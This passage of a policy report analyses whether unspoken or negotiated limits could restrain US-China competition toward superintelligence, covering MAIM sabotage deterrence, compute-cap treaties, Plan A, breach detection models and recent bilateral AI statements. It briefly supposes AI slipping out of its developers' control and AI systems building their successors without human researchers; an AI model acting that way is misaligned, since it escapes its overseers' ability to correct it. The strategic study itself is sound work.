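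The plan is only partly tacit, because the pledge would be explicit. Mazarr grants that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, and he relies on the other three elements to make an attack look pointless. He names neither Kahn nor Schelling, but he proposes the kind of limit that Schelling thought could last. Both countries would compete as hard as they liked on AI but would not attack each other's AI industry at all.

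The plan depends heavily on the forecast. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change the calculation on both sides. Resilience is also hard for a rival to interpret, because well-protected data centres are equally useful to a country that fears attack and to one preparing a bid for dominance.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would let another pursue AI dominance unchallenged. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every country, and one that kept control would have power over all the others. Rivals would have good reason to disable the project in either case, and they probably could, because the most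 advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide and very expensive to bury. A state that understood this wouldn't make the attempt.

The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers. It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI states, and that they only need to all recognize their situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations. The basic version is therefore as tacit as any limit Schelling described.

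The authors also use an escalation ladder, which has five broad steps where Kahn's has 44. Their steps are spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. They don't credit the ladder to Kahn, and their bibliography includes neither *On Escalation* nor anything by Schelling. They do cite Kahn's earlier book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) when they say that strategy for superintelligence requires thinking about the unthinkable.

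Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff needs to be actively maintained. They want governments to spell out the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war, and to develop cyber options so that leaders have an alternative to missiles. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. States would keep advanced chips away from smugglers and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. Eventually, slow development supervised by several states would replace the standoff.

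MAIM belongs mostly to the one of Kahn's two classes of strategy that exploits an opponent's fear that the conflict will leave its present level, whereas Mazarr wants the rivals to compete within that level. But the lowest steps of the MAIM ladder are already part of ordinary competition. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states now treat cyberattacks as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects remain far outside accepted behaviour. Covert sabotage is harder to place. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, which Fischerkeller and Harknett counted as exceeding the ceiling of agreed competition.

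### Whether the threat is believable

Mazarr disagrees with the case for MAIM. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for starting one. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the chance of a terrible mistake would be high. He also argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, not on a standing threat to strike first.

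Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption and say that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation. They blame the danger of miscalculation on the race for superintelligence, which would frighten governments whether or not anyone had written about MAIM. They offer a threshold, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. Most projections, they say, put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. A deterrent can also work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the generals haven't said how destructive an attack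 would have to be.

The grid example is less comforting than it looks because the threat may well have deterred an attack, but it didn't keep Volt Typhoon out of the utilities. A company could approach a recursion in the same gradual way, by handing its AI systems a little more of the research each month, and Delaney warns of this kind of salami-slicing. The MAIM ladder doesn't solve the problem because it only has steps for the saboteur, and none for the developer whose conduct the threat is supposed to limit.

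Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that the threat might not deter even if everyone believed it. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it didn't deter. The racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose safer methods of development, and a series of escalating interventions would show it how alarmed its rivals were.

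This reply is reasonable about costs but much weaker about communication. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. That may be true of deterrence in general, but a government can't learn how alarmed Beijing is from damage it blames on Moscow or its own engineers. Hidden sabotage might therefore delay a project without teaching anyone where the limit lies. Open sabotage would make the limit clearer but carry a greater risk of war, and Kahn's doubts about leaders who were too sure of their control after Tonkin would fully apply.

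Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. They are personal guesses, but even Delaney, who thinks each step is more likely than not, ends up thinking that the whole sequence probably won't happen.

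The first two camps disagree largely about trust. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. Their analysis suggests that Hendrycks and Khoja are nearly right about a rival that is sure America will gain a decisive advantage and that America intends to use it, but too pessimistic about a rival that has doubts.

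### Agreements that inspectors can check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want more than either camp offers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and they regard even a 10 per cent chance of this as unacceptable. Kahn thought the nuclear threshold might survive a first breach, but in their view, if the first misaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, the limit on AI must never be breached.

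They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The ban is strict. The authors estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

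The agreement would also restrict research, which its authors admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. Because the upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, a little over four years of research at that rate would let a developer match a model at the upper limit with a training run small enough to need no permission.

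Scher and colleagues explain why one-sided or voluntary restraint would fail, though they don't discuss tacit limits by name. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both governments volunteered their chips for monitoring, each would assume that the other was hiding some. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary pauses for a similar reason, and add that armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid.

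Plan A rests on the same distrust but aims for a shorter delay. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, released the plan in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He calls it "trustless", meaning that each side should gain from it even if the other cheats as hard as it can. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability, stop for some years at about the level of the most brilliant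 people, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Unspoken restraint would not get them started, because in the scenario American analysts keep warning that if the United States slowed down by itself, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage.

The planners estimate that they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Much depends on this figure, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and differing intuitions within the team. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total. If a country had ten million chips, 1.5 per cent would be 150,000.

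Plan A also warns against moving too slowly. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. An AI agreement could fail the same way, and no court could hold Washington or Beijing to it. Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions but would allow members to disrupt a project that persisted, which is similar to MAIM with inspections added. Hendrycks and Khoja start from sabotage and reach a similar position, since they expect the threat of it to push reluctant states into accepting verification.

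An AI treaty, like the ban on poison gas, would need more than signatures to hold. But enemies could have arrived at the rule "no gas" without a treaty, whereas no government could work out a limit of 10^24 operations, or a ceiling that rises on an agreed schedule, by watching what its rival did.

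## Whether unspoken limits could hold between AI rivals

### Which limits stand out

Rivals would have to negotiate a numerical limit like 10^24 operations, but they could arrive at some other limits on AI competition without negotiating. The table compares five candidates with Schelling's view that lasting limits are simple, mark a difference in kind rather than degree, and rest on things both sides can see. One candidate concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

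| Candidate limit | Kind or degree? | Would the other side see a breach? | Where the line blurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear use | Kind | Probably not before a launch | An officer has two minutes to approve a machine's advice |
| No physical attack on data centres | Kind | At once | Some data centres also serve armed forces |
| No sabotage of training | Kind | Often not, since damage can look like a bug | Spying may cause damage by accident |
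| No theft of model weights | Kind | Perhaps never, since the owner still has its copy | A rival can train a new model on the old one's answers |
| A cap on computing power | Degree | Only with inspectors | Slightly higher caps look just as reasonable |

The ban on physical attack would hold best because each government can see whether its buildings have been hit, much as the Chinese could see that no bombs fell on Manchuria. The ban on stealing model weights is simpler than the 2015 pledge on commercial theft because it applies whatever the thief's purpose, but a victim may never learn of the theft.

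The best candidate for an unspoken limit is that the United States and China leave each other's AI industries alone. Mazarr wants this, but MAIM depends on an attack on a data centre remaining a real possibility. Schelling thought that the threat of gas in return had upheld the rule against gas, so a limit and a threat can support each other. But under MAIM the threat is to attack in response to research, not to retaliate in kind, and each year without such an attack would make the threat harder to believe.

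None of the first four limits slows the development of AI. Only the cap does, and it is also the only one that is a matter of degree. A ban on all training would be a difference in kind, but even Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs. So rivals might well reach an unspoken understanding about how they fight over AI while racing towards superintelligence as fast as before.

### Whether anyone would notice a breach

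Any limit on development also depends on someone noticing when a rival exceeds it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary on MAIM, argues that governments would often miss breaches or see ones that hadn't happened. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. The commentary's example is DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

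Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, Washington might mistake this for a bid to build superintelligence and begin sabotage for no reason. Or it might overlook a powerful new design and do nothing. At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some at several sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than any agency could confirm it. Monitoring a rival's progress can also look like cheating, because a spy with enough access to check the work can usually steal it too.

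The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks because R1 roughly matched the best American models of its day without surpassing them, and its developers published it. An agency that missed it had therefore overlooked a follower, not a secret leader. The overlap between monitoring and theft is a more serious problem, especially for an unspoken limit, because a spy, unlike a treaty inspector, has no permission to be there and no way to show that he came only to count chips and not to steal.

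Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a warning would leave during a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The country that starts six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer left to borrow as the gap closes. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, the leader therefore has twelve months to find out and restart.

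That time shrinks as the pause goes on. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later has more of it to use. A project that started after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in only 5.7. By then the leader is still as far ahead as it was on the first day, but it has less than half as long to respond.

Gan then asks when a country would gain by cheating. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the average result of cheating is then also about 2.5. As the time available shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance at 32 per cent, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on this than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's baseline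 costs, the pause stops being worth the cost of inspection after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader takes two months to restart.

The pause would last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries committed to the same safety research and could verify it, and until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause would never start. Pausing is also harder for closely matched rivals. A follower six months behind the leader, but with equal computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months using only its own research, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

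These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. Yet in the same example, if a follower cheated from the start and met no response for three years, the leader would still restart on schedule and reach the final milestone first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

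The shrinking warning time depends less on these choices, because it results from the supply of chips growing while the AI models stay the same. Plan A, with its five-year pause, would need to slow that growth or make monitoring much cheaper. An unspoken pause would be harder to sustain. In Gan's analysis, countries pay for monitoring under an agreed protocol, and even then about two in three attempts to cheat would succeed, because the chance of detection is 32 per cent.

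### When one breach could win the contest

Enemies often keep limits because whoever breaks one now will suffer for it later. A small game, invented for this report, shows what happens when there may be no later round.

Two rivals meet in round after round. Each gets 3 in a round if both keep a limit and 1 if both break it, while a rival that breaks it alone gets 5. Each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and responds to any breach by breaking the limit in every later round. Keeping the limit is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the limit is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more, so a rival that values the next round at 90 per cent of this one has ample reason to keep it.

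Now suppose the first breach has a probability *q* of winning the contest outright, which gives the winner a payoff of 5 in every later round. Restraint then requires *d*(1 − *q*) to be at least 1/2. At *d* = 0.9, restraint fails once *q* exceeds about 0.44, and more patience raises that threshold only slightly. Even a rival that cared about the future almost as much as the present would break the limit if *q* were above one half, because at one half the gamble between 5 and 1 has the same average payoff as restraint.

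Fear of the prize does much more to sustain restraint. If a winner had an even chance of losing control of its AI and getting nothing from then on, winning would be worth only 2.5 a round on average. At *d* = 0.9, restraint would then hold even if breaching the limits guaranteed a win.

Researchers at RAND have built fuller models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race to AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. Each country chooses a cautious or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*, but if either accelerates, both lose *c* from the added danger. If a cautious country has a chance *x* of beating an accelerating one, a country does better by accelerating against a cautious rival when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)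 is greater than *c*.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and a cautious country would beat a hasty one only 20 per cent of the time. Hurrying is then worth 3 to a country. If the harm from the shared danger is less than 3, both countries hurry whatever they expect the other to do. If the harm is more than 3, each country wants to do what the other does, so mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable. Schelling's focal points are most useful in this second case, because an obvious stopping place can help two governments only if both would rather stop.

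In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. The threat of permanent retaliation can support caution if arrival is unlikely in each round and mutual caution brings better results in the meantime. As arrival looks more certain, the condition for restraint approaches the single-round condition, because a threat about later rounds means little when there will be none. Restraint based on retaliation would therefore be weakest just before AGI arrived. Abraham and colleagues add that retaliation works only if countries can detect a breach. They also make the optimistic assumption that both governments perceive the risks in the same way.

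*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. It finds that cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate in such games, but here it makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. A growing risk of catastrophe for both countries could make cooperation possible.

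The fear of losing can also defeat deterrence. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the threat of nuclear destruction no longer deters a government that considers losing its sovereignty worse. This follows if the winner takes everything. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, which would make *q* small for any one breach and leave time to respond. Much of his disagreement with MAIM is about how large *q* is.

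### What Washington and Beijing have said aloud

The United States and China have stated at least one limit openly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and neither government gave up much, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement still gave them a simple rule they could choose to keep, much as the Geneva Protocol had done for gas.

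American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

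Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. If one country's AI system damaged a network in the other, a quick call might persuade the victim that it was an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. As of 17 November, the next round of talks was still due, and it is unclear whether it took place before the month ended.

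Two days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. He said in a single sentence that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version allows no exceptions, but the second lets each government decide which actions are major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

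The 2024 statement set a clearer limit, since everybody knows which weapons are nuclear. The new understanding is weak in much the same way as the 2015 pledge, which depended on a thief's purpose. A missile looks the same whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour, approved it in a second, or never saw it. Talks could help the two governments agree on what "involved" and "major" mean, but neither could check the other's compliance by watching its strikes.

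The understanding also placed no limits on the AI race. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the competition would not affect the agreement on military use. This is consistent with Kahn's idea of an agreed battle, in which rivals keep fighting while they observe some limits.

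### Companies, and the question of constant contact

Governments talk to each other about limits, but companies build most of the models. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country directs its firms, and they leave for later work the case where companies are players themselves. Without that assumption, signals are harder to read. If an American company begins an enormous training run, Beijing may not know whether Washington ordered it, allowed it or failed to notice. By contrast, American pilots in Korea stayed south of the Yalu under orders, so the Chinese could treat their conduct as US policy.

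Companies could also keep limits of their own. If two competing American laboratories each discovered a weakness in a common form of encryption, they might jointly promise to keep the details secret and to stop their models from helping anyone exploit it.

Each laboratory would then hold back something it could have used or published. But the promise would be explicit, and it would limit what the laboratories shared, not what they tried to discover. It would also be easier to keep than a promise between an American company and a Chinese one, because both laboratories would answer to the same government and courts. Even then, a limit that only two companies keep may not last, because a third may soon be able to do what they chose not to.

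Fischerkeller and Harknett tied agreed competition to cyberspace because they thought only interconnected networks put rivals in constant contact. AI rivals have some of this contact because laboratories store their weights and research on networks that foreign hackers can reach, and companies study each other's published papers and public models. Gan's figure of 81 per cent implies a great deal of contact, though it comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measuring how ideas spread.

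Unlike an intrusion into a rival's network, training a model happens inside a developer's own data centres, and a rival may learn the result only when the model is released. Large training runs are also far rarer than network intrusions, so rivals have fewer chances to learn what the other will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett could treat most thefts as small because each stolen design changed little, but one stolen set of weights could give a rival the result of years of work. Their account fits the spying around AI laboratories, much of which already takes place in cyberspace, better than the race to build a stronger model.
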